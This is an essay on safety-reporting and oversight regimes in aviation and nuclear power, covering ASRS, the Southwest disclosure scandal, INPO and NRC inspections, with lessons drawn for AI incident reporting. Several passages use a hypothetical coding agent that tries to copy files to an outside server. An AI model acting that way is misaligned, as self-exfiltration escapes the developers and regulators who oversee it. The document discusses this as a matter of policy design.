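Controllers at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Much of this increase came from kinds of incident that nobody had reported before. Reports of losses of separation, the only kind in both years' figures, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so a threefold increase is a better estimate of the gain in candour than a sixtyfold one. For pilots, Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives an increase of more than 75 percent.

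Even the threefold increase cannot be attributed to protection alone, because the duty to report began at the same time and Naviair briefed its controllers extensively. The fall in Danish reports in 1998 is better evidence of the effect of protection, and something similar happened in the Netherlands. In 1998 the crew of a Delta Air Lines jet taking off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to stop when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, which found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to Moxon, reports from Dutch controllers still fell by half.

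In the new reports, the Danish authority found many cases in which aircraft entered a runway without permission, or nearly did. Analysts found that the problem mainly affected leisure flying at one airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights. The authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported runway incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The rise may well mean that the campaign made pilots more alert to the problem. The later fall is harder to interpret, because private pilots may have become less willing to report this particular mistake. A general decline in reporting is an unlikely explanation, since total reports averaged about 3,700 a year, close to the 2002 figure.

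### Regulation 376/2014

The European Union first required its members to run compulsory reporting systems in 2003, but the results were uneven. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), individuals still feared repercussions. National authorities also withheld data from the shared European database because they feared that others would use it to compare safety performance for commercial purposes. Hospitals had similar concerns about league tables.

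The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, engineers and other listed staff to report significant risks within 72 hours of learning of them, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the authority. If the employer's analysis identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days and should normally send final ones within three months. If the employer's remedy is inadequate, the authority must make sure the employer does more.

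The regulation protects reporters, whom it defines as natural persons, and other people mentioned in a report. Governments may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. If they open disciplinary or administrative proceedings on other evidence, they may not use the report against the reporter or the people it mentions. Employers may not penalise any of these people for what the report contains. All three protections lapse for wilful misconduct, or where someone seriously disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in a professional duty. Injured people can still sue, subject to national law.

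A company gets some indirect benefit, because the regulation also forbids authorities and organisations from using incident information to attribute blame or liability to anyone. But the company has no immunity comparable to the reporter's, and it can face penalties for failing to analyse reports or act on them.

The European Commission (2021) said that the regulation had increased the number of reports and improved their quality. But the legal protection was incomplete in practice, because some countries had not designated the body meant to hear reporters' complaints, and most had not made the required arrangements between their aviation and judicial authorities. A controller in one of those countries could not be sure how a prosecutor would treat a report, which was the problem in the Dutch case.

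### Reports, rates and accidents

The evidence that protection produces more reports is fairly strong, but there is much less evidence that it prevents accidents. Reynard thinks it reasonable to believe that ASRS has saved lives but admits that nobody can document an accident that did not happen.

Crashes are so rare that the effect of a reporting system on them is difficult to measure even in principle. Suppose a small country has one fatal airline accident every ten years on average, and a new reporting system halves the risk. The chance of a decade without a fatal accident would rise from about 37 percent to about 61 percent, so a safe decade would be weak evidence that the system worked. Better evidence comes from intermediate steps, such as the 70 bulletins that led to action in the first months of ASRS or the discovery of a runway problem at one Danish airport.

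Report counts are a poor substitute for accident rates in aviation too. Reports that controllers sent directly to ASRS fell 97 percent, from 1,689 in 2006 to 56 in 2011, because controllers had begun to use ATSAP. Anyone who used report counts to measure danger would have wrongly concluded that these controllers had almost stopped making mistakes, and that Danish air traffic control had become 65 times more dangerous in a year.

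Counts of voluntary reports are unsuitable for ranking or punishing companies, so a regulator loses little by giving up that use. Rates have to come from data that people do not choose whether to submit, such as FOQA recordings.

### Protecting people and protecting companies

Most of the evidence from aviation concerns individuals. Companies can obtain protection too, but under different programmes and on different terms.

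| Programme | Who supplies the data | Who gets protection |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Any individual | The person who files |
| ASAP | Airline employees | The employee, if the committee accepts the report |
| FOQA | The airline, from its flight recorders | The airline and its employees |
| Danish law of 2001 | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports | The person who files |
| Regulation 376/2014 | Individuals, through their employers | The person who files and others in the report |
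| FAA voluntary disclosure | Airlines and manufacturers | The company, if it corrects the violation |

Under voluntary disclosure, the FAA forgoes a fine if a company reports its own violation before the agency discovers it, stops the violation and agrees on a lasting remedy. The FAA can read everything the company submits, whereas it never sees an identifiable ASRS report about an ordinary mistake. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA may refuse these terms and shut a company down if it doubts the company is qualified to operate. Companies can also abuse the programme, as Southwest Airlines did to keep uninspected aircraft in service.

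The distinction matters for AI because the legal duty to report falls mainly on companies. In the European Union, it falls on the *provider* of an AI system or model (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). A law that copied ASRS would protect individual employees, but the company would still decide what to put in its official report and fear the consequences.

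Regulators also cannot assume that companies would respond to protection as pilots did. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the resulting crash, so pilots have a strong motive to report hazards once they no longer fear punishment. A frontier developer lacks that motive because others would bear most of the harm. Even if it were protected from fines, it could still lose customers if a near miss became public.

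Employees of AI developers might benefit from a somewhat different kind of protection from the one pilots have. An engineer who finds that a coding agent tried to copy files to an outside server has no licence for a regulator to suspend, so a waiver of penalties like the FAA's would be of little use. The engineer is more likely to fear the employer, which makes the European ban on retaliation by employers a more useful model, particularly if the engineer can also report to someone outside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends both whistleblower protection and incident reporting for AI, and Regulation 376/2014 combines the two in aviation.

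Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for flight crews. A report about an altitude mistake could have come from any of thousands of crews, but only a few companies train frontier models. A useful account of what an agent did might identify the developer, and perhaps the team, even after an analyst had removed every name. Pilots and controllers also know that the other party to an incident may report it and that radar may have recorded it, whereas an agent's attempt to copy files during an internal test may leave evidence only in logs that the developer controls.

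FOQA is the closest aviation precedent for protecting those logs. It covers a company's internal data as well as its staff, and it does not rely on people reporting their own mistakes. But the FAA protects the data only if it has already approved the airline's programme, including the airline's plans for collecting the data and acting on the findings. An AI regulator offering similar protection could likewise require a developer to log every run of its agents, so that the developer could not choose which failures to record.

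## Southwest Airlines and the risk of regulatory capture

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections on 46 of its Boeing 737s. It reported the lapse under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, which waives the fine if a company stops a violation at once and fixes its cause. Southwest kept flying the aircraft for another eight days, and the FAA official who supervised its maintenance allowed it to do so.

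The inspections were for cracks in the fuselage. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and a flight attendant died. The FAA later issued an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order, requiring airlines to inspect older 737s every 4,500 flights. An airline must ground any aircraft that has missed such an inspection.

The FAA is part of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), and the DOT's inspector general audits the FAA's work. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA’s Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), Southwest flew aircraft in breach of the directive for up to nine months and carried about six million passengers on them. The FAA counted 59,791 of these flights, according to AviationPros. Southwest made 1,451 flights after telling the FAA about the breach, and several of the aircraft landed repeatedly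 at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest finally checked the aircraft, it found that five had cracks of the kind covered by the directive.

### The inspectors who objected

*Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the record of a hearing by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, includes testimony from Bobby Boutris, an inspector in the FAA office that oversaw Southwest. Boutris had been complaining about the airline's maintenance records since 2003. In early 2007, as he prepared to inspect how Southwest tracked directives, the airline asked his supervisor to assign someone else. In February he warned Southwest that he would also look at the records of individual aircraft. Southwest discovered the missed inspections on 14 March, the day before he was due to start, and told the supervisor on 15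 March.

Boutris concluded that Southwest had searched its records because he was about to inspect them. If he was right, the FAA gave up a penalty in exchange for information it would soon have found itself.

The supervisor encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure. The airline did so on 19 March and stated on the form that the violation had ceased. Boutris learned otherwise after a night inspection in Chicago, where he saw mechanics repairing a cracked fuselage. He testified that Southwest made a similar disclosure on 20 March, covering 70 aircraft that had missed a check of the rudder's backup hydraulic system. Southwest again stated that the violation had ceased but, by his account, flew the aircraft for ten more days.

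The FAA moved faster against Boutris than against the airline. His supervisor passed on an anonymous complaint about him, reportedly from someone at Southwest. Nobody substantiated it, but the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months. The office manager, who had asked for an investigation of the flights, lost his post in May. Douglas Peters, another inspector who objected, testified that a manager had warned him not to jeopardise his career and that of his wife, who also worked for the FAA. The FAA's internal reviewers had found by April that the supervisor was complicit, but the agency did not begin enforcement action against Southwest until November. By then, Boutris and Peters had taken their evidence to congressional staff and to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers.

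On 6 March 2008 the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The committee's chairman announced the hearing the next day and held it on 3 April. The Dallas Observer reported that Southwest later called the fine unfair, because the FAA had known about the missed inspections and had not stopped the flights. A lenient official can therefore give a company an argument against a later penalty, as well as a waiver. In March 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million, or about $125 for each flight in breach of the directive. The sum would double if the airline failed to make specified improvements. FlightGlobal counted 13, some of which went beyond what the regulations required.

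### How a non-punitive channel can lead to capture

After the hearing, the Transportation Secretary appointed a panel to review the FAA's approach to safety. Its findings suggest that regulatory capture does not require bribery. *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008) recounts that the supervisor at the Southwest office admitted knowingly letting unairworthy aircraft fly and said he thought grounding them would have "negative consequences for the FAA".

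A non-punitive channel can encourage capture because it makes the regulator depend on the firm's goodwill. An official who rejects a disclosure may receive fewer in future, while nobody sees the accidents that strictness prevents. The official can therefore sincerely believe that leniency is good for safety. Other arrangements at the FAA also encouraged capture. Most airline inspectors dealt with a single airline, often for many years. Since 2003 the agency had also defined its customers as the people and companies that asked for its services, which in practice meant airlines and not passengers.

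Secrecy also meant that few people knew enough to object. The FAA keeps accepted disclosures from the public, so passengers could not know that Southwest was still flying the 46 aircraft. Inside the agency, one supervisor could accept a disclosure and close the case without a manager reviewing either decision. Only his subordinates were well placed to notice, and he controlled their assignments.

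Staff who move between the regulator and the firm can weaken the remaining checks. A former FAA inspector handled Southwest's disclosures and managed its compliance with directives. At the FAA, he had overseen the airline and reported to the same supervisor, and he started at Southwest two weeks after leaving. Such moves can give a company useful expertise, but an official may find it hard to doubt a former colleague or antagonise a possible employer.

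Once a firm expects the regulator to accept whatever it discloses, it can use disclosure to gain immunity for a breach it does not intend to stop at once. The FAA's written conditions should have prevented this. Sabatini (2008), in *Critical Lapses in FAA Safety Oversight of Airlines*, explained to the committee on the FAA's behalf that they covered only inadvertent violations. Southwest's original oversight may have been inadvertent, but the 1,451 later flights were not. Earlier remedies had not lasted either. The inspector general found that Southwest had violated four directives eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008, and that the FAA had repeatedly accepted disclosures without ensuring that the airline had solved the underlying problem.

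A frontier developer could exploit a safe harbour in the same way. It might report that its coding agent had tried to copy files to an outside server, promise a fix and keep running the agent in the meantime. If the regulator did not check that the fix had been made, the developer could report the same fault a few months later and receive another waiver, and the regulator would know about the danger without doing anything to reduce it.

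Capture explains only part of what went wrong at the Southwest office. FAA inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with directives since 1999, and they had not carried out 21 key inspections for at least five years. With so little oversight, the airline could have missed its own inspections for months without the FAA noticing, even if there had been no disclosure programme.

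### The defence of voluntary disclosure

Nicholas Sabatini, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, apologised for the Southwest case but asked Congress not to abandon the programmes. He recalled that airlines had once warned employees against cooperating with the FAA and had fixed mistakes privately, so other airlines learned nothing from them. He credited voluntary reports with improvements in de-icing, airport signs, air traffic procedures and maintenance. In some cases, an airline reported that its mechanics had installed equipment incorrectly, and the FAA used the report to clarify the instructions for mechanics elsewhere. Sabatini told the committee that, without the programmes, the FAA had received less than 5 percent of the information it was now getting.

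These are an agency's claims about its own programmes, and Sabatini did not estimate how many accidents the programmes had prevented. He also argued that the problem was confined to one office, citing a special audit that found airlines complying with more than 99 percent of the directives checked. But four days after the hearing, inspectors re-examined 17 of American Airlines' MD-80 aircraft and found that 16 did not comply with a directive on wiring. American grounded all its MD-80s and cancelled 3,100 flights. Many airline officials thought the FAA had read the directive too literally because it was under pressure to look tough.

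Stimpson and colleagues also wanted to keep the programmes. They found near-unanimous support for them among the airlines and FAA staff they interviewed, though the airlines' support is unsurprising because they benefit from the waivers. Their better argument is that airline accidents had become so rare that the FAA had to learn from small events, which often only the people involved knew about. They compared the disclosure programme with similar ones at nine other federal agencies and found its rules tighter than most. They thought the problem was that the FAA had failed to follow those rules.

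They also found a sign that a scandal can easily make employees less candid. Some airlines told them that employee reports had fallen substantially just after the hearing, although industry-wide reporting was close to its earlier level by September. The hearing had mainly criticised waivers for companies, but employees who reported under a separate programme seem to have feared losing their own protection.

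From May 2008 the FAA required an office manager and a senior airline official to sign each disclosure. Before the FAA closed a case, the manager also had to confirm that the airline had completed its remedy. The FAA promised to make inspectors consider whether a company had reported the same violation before. It also began work on a rule to make former inspectors wait two years before representing an airline they had overseen.

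The inspector general went further, proposing that the FAA rotate supervisors between offices and create an independent office to investigate safety concerns raised by its employees. The FAA rejected rotation as impractical and expensive, estimating that it would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone. Instead of an independent office, it offered a new internal reporting system, which the inspector general called unacceptable because it merely added to a process that had already failed. Stimpson and colleagues thought neither rotation nor an independent office was necessary if the FAA sent outside managers to review troubled offices and any office whose managers had been in place for more than three years.

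Later events support the inspector general's caution. AVweb's *DOT* reported that in early 2020 the inspector general again criticised the FAA for lax oversight of Southwest. The airline had made more than 150,000 flights on second-hand aircraft that did not meet US standards, and the FAA had accepted its argument that the risks were low. The FAA's deference to Southwest seems to have continued after the new controls on disclosures were introduced, though this does not show that the controls failed.

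### Giving a third party the regulator's information

The FAA's new signatures came mostly from people inside the same relationship. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had proposed an outside check in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They favoured cooperation between regulators and firms, but recognised that repeated dealings, trust and the discretion to forgive encourage both cooperation and capture. Moving officials around or taking away their discretion would reduce capture, but also make cooperation harder.

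Their remedy, which they called *tripartism*, was to bring in a third party such as a trade union, consumer group or environmental group. The third party would receive all the information the regulator had, take part in negotiations with the firm and have the same power as the regulator to take the firm to court.

An invented example shows how this changes the firm's incentives. Suppose that breaking a rule saves a company $2 million and the penalty is $10 million. The company has a financial reason to comply only if the chance of a penalty is above 20 percent, so a captured regulator that penalises 10 percent of breaches does not deter it. If a third party sees the same reports and successfully pursues half of the breaches that the regulator ignores, the chance of a penalty rises to 55 percent, which gives the company a financial reason to comply. The company could try to capture the third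 party too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

The full form of the remedy conflicts with a non-punitive channel. Few companies would volunteer a mistake to a regulator if a campaign group could read the report and sue over it. Public access alone deterred reporting in Danish aviation.

A narrower version might avoid this. The third party could read disclosures in confidence and challenge only the regulator's decision to grant protection, on the grounds that the company had not stopped the violation, had not fixed it or had reported it before. It could not sue over the original mistake. In the Southwest case, a third party with this power could have checked the airline's statement that the violation had ceased against the flight records of the 46 aircraft. Companies would probably stay almost as candid, since one that had met the conditions would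 have little to fear, though nobody has tested this in aviation.

Choosing the third party is harder. At many airlines, unions already help decide which employee reports qualify for protection, but they represent the employees who want it, not the passengers. Stimpson and colleagues preferred audits by the inspector general, who can keep information confidential but belongs to the same department as the FAA. For AI, an independent testing organisation might have the necessary expertise, but it would have to protect details that would help an attacker and not depend on developers for income. A third-party check would matter most where outsiders can see little of what the government learns, as in current US federal testing of AI models.

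### Unused data before the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) told Congress. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB investigates US transport accidents and is independent of the FAA.

Records of earlier close encounters already existed. The NTSB's first estimate counted 944,179 commercial flights into or out of the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, and 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came close to each other (KBIA, 2025). In 85 of these, or about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The totals are uncertain because later estimates conflicted with the first, according to the NTSB staff presentation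 *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026).

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal. Price said the first estimates came from the FAA's programme for pooling and analysing safety data. At the 2008 Southwest hearing, Sabatini had promised to expand that programme so that the FAA could detect dangerous trends across the country.

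The NTSB concluded that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, had failed to review its routes and the available data regularly, and had failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Officials had examined near-collisions one at a time, Gizmodo reported, and investigators found no evidence of the annual route reviews the FAA was supposed to conduct. Poor information sharing between the FAA and the Defense Department also contributed, according to FedScoop. Other causes included controllers' over-reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, according to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026).

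The Washington case looks more like neglect than capture. At Southwest, an official knew about a specific violation and let the airline profit from it, and managers sidelined the people who objected. In Washington, the FAA was running its own air traffic system, and no airline stood to gain from a helicopter route that endangered its passengers. The NTSB found that the FAA had warnings in several places and did not put them together. An agency that oversees its own operations may be reluctant to find fault with them, but that is a different problem from serving the firms it regulates.

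The two failures need partly different remedies. Separating duties and restricting job moves would have made it harder for the Southwest supervisor to make that decision, but neither would have led anyone to count helicopter encounters. That required analysts with time to look for patterns and managers with a duty to respond. Giving outsiders access to the data could help with both problems, since a pilots' union or a university team might have noticed the 85 closest encounters before the collision.

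Outsiders who find a danger may still be unable to make the regulator act. The NTSB made 33 recommendations after the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, but it has no power to enforce them. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reported in September that the board had judged the FAA's responses to 11 of them unacceptable. A law that lets AI developers report near misses without penalty could therefore also require the regulator to analyse the reports together and answer any warning by a fixed date, with written reasons if it decides to do nothing.

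## Confidential plant evaluations and public enforcement in US nuclear power

The FAA office that oversaw Southwest both accepted confidential disclosures and enforced the rules. In US nuclear power, two organisations divide similar jobs between them. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the plant operators fund and govern, evaluates each plant and keeps the results private. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, inspects the same plants, publishes its findings and can fine an operator or order a reactor to shut down.

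### Why the industry founded INPO

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the crew noticed in time, but no effective warning reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission under John Kemeny investigated the accident, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, partly under the commission's influence.

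The operators had a strong reason to care about one another's safety, because the industry believed that a serious accident at any plant could close all of them. Rees (1994) calls the result "communitarian regulation", and the book's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this belief. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes operators share the cost of one another's accidents. If the damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance of $500 million, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors.

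### How INPO evaluates a plant

INPO describes its current procedure in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. A team visits each plant about every two years. Visits alternate between a full peer review, which has traditionally involved 18 to 25 experts, and a smaller one whose size depends on the plant's recent performance. Many team members work at other plants, and INPO expected utilities to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. The team watches crews respond to simulated emergencies, observes maintenance and refuelling where it can, and compares what it sees with standards that often exceed federal requirements.

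INPO then gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and presents the results to the utility's chief executive. During the presentation, the team often adds subjective impressions, which INPO kept out of its formal evaluation reports in the 1980s.

The rating could also embarrass an executive in front of the rest of the industry. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives each company's ratings. INPO still holds a conference for chief executives, but it now tells members not to share plant-specific results, so the practice may have changed.

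A poor evaluation can also have financial consequences, because INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' collective insurer. NEIL looks for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant, and an insurer with that information can also charge a badly run plant more. If a utility does not respond to criticism, INPO can go to the utility's board of directors and eventually suspend the utility's membership.

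The ratings are therefore confidential but still have consequences. INPO uses safety data to hold managers accountable as well as to help them learn, so if Deming is right, we should expect managers to try to make the data look better. They have less opportunity to do this than an English ambulance trust did, because INPO's evaluators visit the plant and know the work. They also have less to fear from being candid, because members may not share the reports with outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and are expected to keep them out of litigation.

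### Peach Bottom

Events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of private pressure. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described them in a confidential letter to directors of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. Austin (1988), a senior company executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

INPO found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining, and told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later it rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately. INPO returned ahead of schedule in October 1986, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4. The NRC had also criticised the plant's management that year, and its chairman had met the chief executive.

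In late 1986 the company placed six contract engineers on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about what they saw, and when that got no result they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Witnesses interviewed by the company described video games, paper-ball fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

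INPO had warned the company for more than two years without solving the problem. It had identified the weak management but did not know how badly the crews were behaving, and it had no legal power to find out. When Pate asked to see the interviews in December 1987, the company resisted and finally let one INPO manager read them at its headquarters.

INPO still went beyond the shutdown order when Pate told the directors that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but would not last, because the trouble had started at headquarters and the company had punished only people at the plant. He also asked the company to send his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and senior NRC officials. The NRC also rejected the company's explanation, so the two organisations reinforced each other on this point.

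### What the NRC publishes and what INPO shares with it

At the time of Peach Bottom, the NRC periodically graded each plant's management. It replaced that system in 2000 because, as the NRC later acknowledged, the grades had been inconsistent and too subjective. Under the current Reactor Oversight Process, inspectors work at each plant all year, specialist teams visit, and the operator submits data every quarter for 17 indicators. The NRC publishes the results in a colour-coded table, where green means normal performance and white, yellow and red mean increasingly serious problems.

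The operator produces the figures, but NRC inspectors check them, and giving the agency inaccurate data can be a violation. The NRC usually responds to a poor indicator or an ordinary inspection finding with more inspection. It reserves fines mainly for deliberate violations, actual safety consequences and conduct that obstructs its oversight. Each year it puts every reactor in one of five performance categories, the last of which requires a shutdown. For 2025 it put five reactors in the second category and none in the last three.

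Under an agreement between the NRC and INPO, the NRC receives some of INPO's general documents and operating data, and its staff can observe some evaluations if the plant agrees. The agreement does not provide for INPO to send the NRC each plant's evaluation report. But if INPO finds something that a plant must report to the NRC, it tells the plant's managers. If it learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the managers do not report it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

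An operator therefore cannot gain immunity by reporting a violation to INPO, as Southwest did by disclosing one to the FAA. INPO's confidentiality protects criticism of plants that comply with the law but are poorly run.

### The unplanned-shutdown indicator

One NRC indicator counts unplanned *scrams*, in which the operators or an automatic system shut a reactor down rapidly, usually by inserting control rods that stop the nuclear reaction. Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), written by the industry's trade association with NRC staff, gives the formula:

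Indicator = (unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000) ÷ hours the reactor was critical in those quarters

A reactor is *critical* when it is sustaining a nuclear reaction. A reactor that runs for 80 percent of the year is critical for about 7,000 hours, so the result is roughly the number of scrams per year of operation. The table shows what the thresholds mean for a reactor that was critical for 8,000 hours.

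| Colour | Indicator value | Scrams in 8,000 hours | Meaning |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Green | Up to 3.0 | 0–3 | Normal inspection |
| White | Above 3.0 | 4–6 | NRC may increase oversight |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | 7–28 | NRC must take specific action |
| Red | Above 25.0 | 29 or more | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

The NRC does not calculate the indicator for a reactor that was critical for fewer than 2,400 hours, because a single scram could push such a reactor over the first threshold. The NRC also does not count planned tests or shutdowns under normal procedures, such as those before a tornado.

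Chance affects this indicator as it affected Deming's red beads. US plants had 92 scrams in 2000, when the country had about 100 reactors. Even if every reactor had the same underlying rate, about one would have four or more scrams in a year. But the NRC first responds by looking more closely, so a false alarm takes some of the operator's time and causes some embarrassment but does not lead to a fine.

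The industry had a different worry, that the indicator would give crews a reason to gamble on fixing a fault when they should shut the reactor down. Suppose a pump that supplies a reactor with water begins to fail. If the crew shuts the reactor down by hand, that adds one to the count. If they try to restart the pump and succeed, there is no scram to report. If they fail, the automatic system will probably shut the reactor down, which also adds one.

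NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) announced a six-month trial of an alternative indicator that industry representatives had proposed. The alternative counted unplanned shutdowns that took the reactor out of operation within 15 minutes, and did not mention scrams. The NRC (2002) reported that the participating plants recorded the same eight events under both definitions during the trial. But when NRC staff applied the new definition to the 92 scrams of 2000, they found it would probably have missed 13. They also concluded that it did nothing to resolve the worry about hesitation, and the NRC kept the old indicator.

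The trial could not have shown whether operators were hesitating to shut down reactors. The NRC still assessed the participating plants on the old indicator, so their crews had the same incentives as before. The count also could not include shutdowns that crews should have ordered but did not. A regulator that counted how often AI developers withdrew a model in an emergency could discourage withdrawals in the same way. It would do better to examine whether each decision was sound, including decisions to keep a model running.

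### The Critical Mass case

INPO also analyses accidents and near misses across the industry, partly from candid interviews with plant employees. It gave the resulting reports to the NRC on condition that the agency keep them secret. In 1984 the campaign group Critical Mass Energy Project requested these reports, but not the plant ratings, under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records.

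The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 precedent, information qualified if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain what it needed or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted 7 to 4 to keep this test for information that the government compels. For information that a company volunteers, the court required only that the company would not customarily release it to the public. Reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) met this easier test.

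The judges did not establish that confidentiality made anyone more candid. In 1991 a panel of the same court had asked for testimony from working-level employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. The full court set that decision aside and reasoned, as a matter of common sense, that people who volunteer information will stop cooperating if the government discloses it.

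The campaigners also alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting and dropped the plan once INPO offered the agency access to a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, objecting that a company could now make information confidential merely by withholding it long enough to establish a custom.

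In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected both tests in a case about food retailers, as FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) explains. "Confidential" now has its ordinary meaning. Under the Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide*, information qualifies if the supplier customarily keeps it private and the government expressly or implicitly promised to keep it confidential. The court left open whether the promise is always necessary. Companies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, even for information they were compelled to supply. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that less information may become public, but some companies may be more willing to share information.

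A 2016 amendment may limit the effect because it lets an agency withhold a record only if the agency can foresee harm from releasing it. According to the Reporters Committee's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, the amendment did not apply to the request in that case.

Like other public-records exemptions, this one does not bar enforcement, so the NRC could still act on what it read in INPO's event reports.

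### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977, found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick was holding back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

The corrosion had been developing for years, but neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had found it. The NRC's indicator for cooling-system leaks was of little use, because it counts leakage from identified sources and stays green up to half the permitted rate. This leak was small, and nobody had traced it to its source.

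The NRC also had a chance to find the damage sooner. In autumn 2001, after other plants had found cracks in similar parts, its staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year. Senior officials instead let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the desire to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the decision.

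Having two evaluators helps most when they rely on different evidence. If each misses a serious fault 20 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time, but that figure may rise to nearly 20 percent if both trust the same inaccurate records. At Davis-Besse, the company gave the NRC false information about its inspections of the reactor lid, and an INPO team that relied on similar assurances would have been misled too.

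After the discovery, each organisation did the job it was suited to. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, and the company agreed to pay a further $28 million to avoid prosecution over the false statements. In 2003 INPO began visiting plants specifically to look for leaks and corrosion in the reactor's cooling system. Neither response makes up for the years in which inspecting the metal directly would have revealed the problem. For AI, the equivalent is for an outside evaluator to test the model and read its original logs instead of relying on the developer's summary.

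### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The NRC is now reducing its inspections. Its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* records a vote on 25 March 2026 for a leaner programme. Together with changes made in 2025 and proposed security changes, the new programme would cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The previous programme required about 2,000 hours a year at each site, so roughly 1,240 would remain.

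Some of the largest cuts are to engineering inspections. NRC staff had proposed reducing them from 280 hours a year to 175, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight* (2026). The commissioners instead approved a 175-hour inspection every three years, or about 58 hours a year, and ordered a review of its effectiveness after 24 months. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) approves new criteria for deciding when an inspection finding is more than minor.

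The NRC will also stop leading mock attacks as security drills at plants by 2028 and will instead observe while the operators run them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A broader proposed rule on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting completed White House review on 30 June (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

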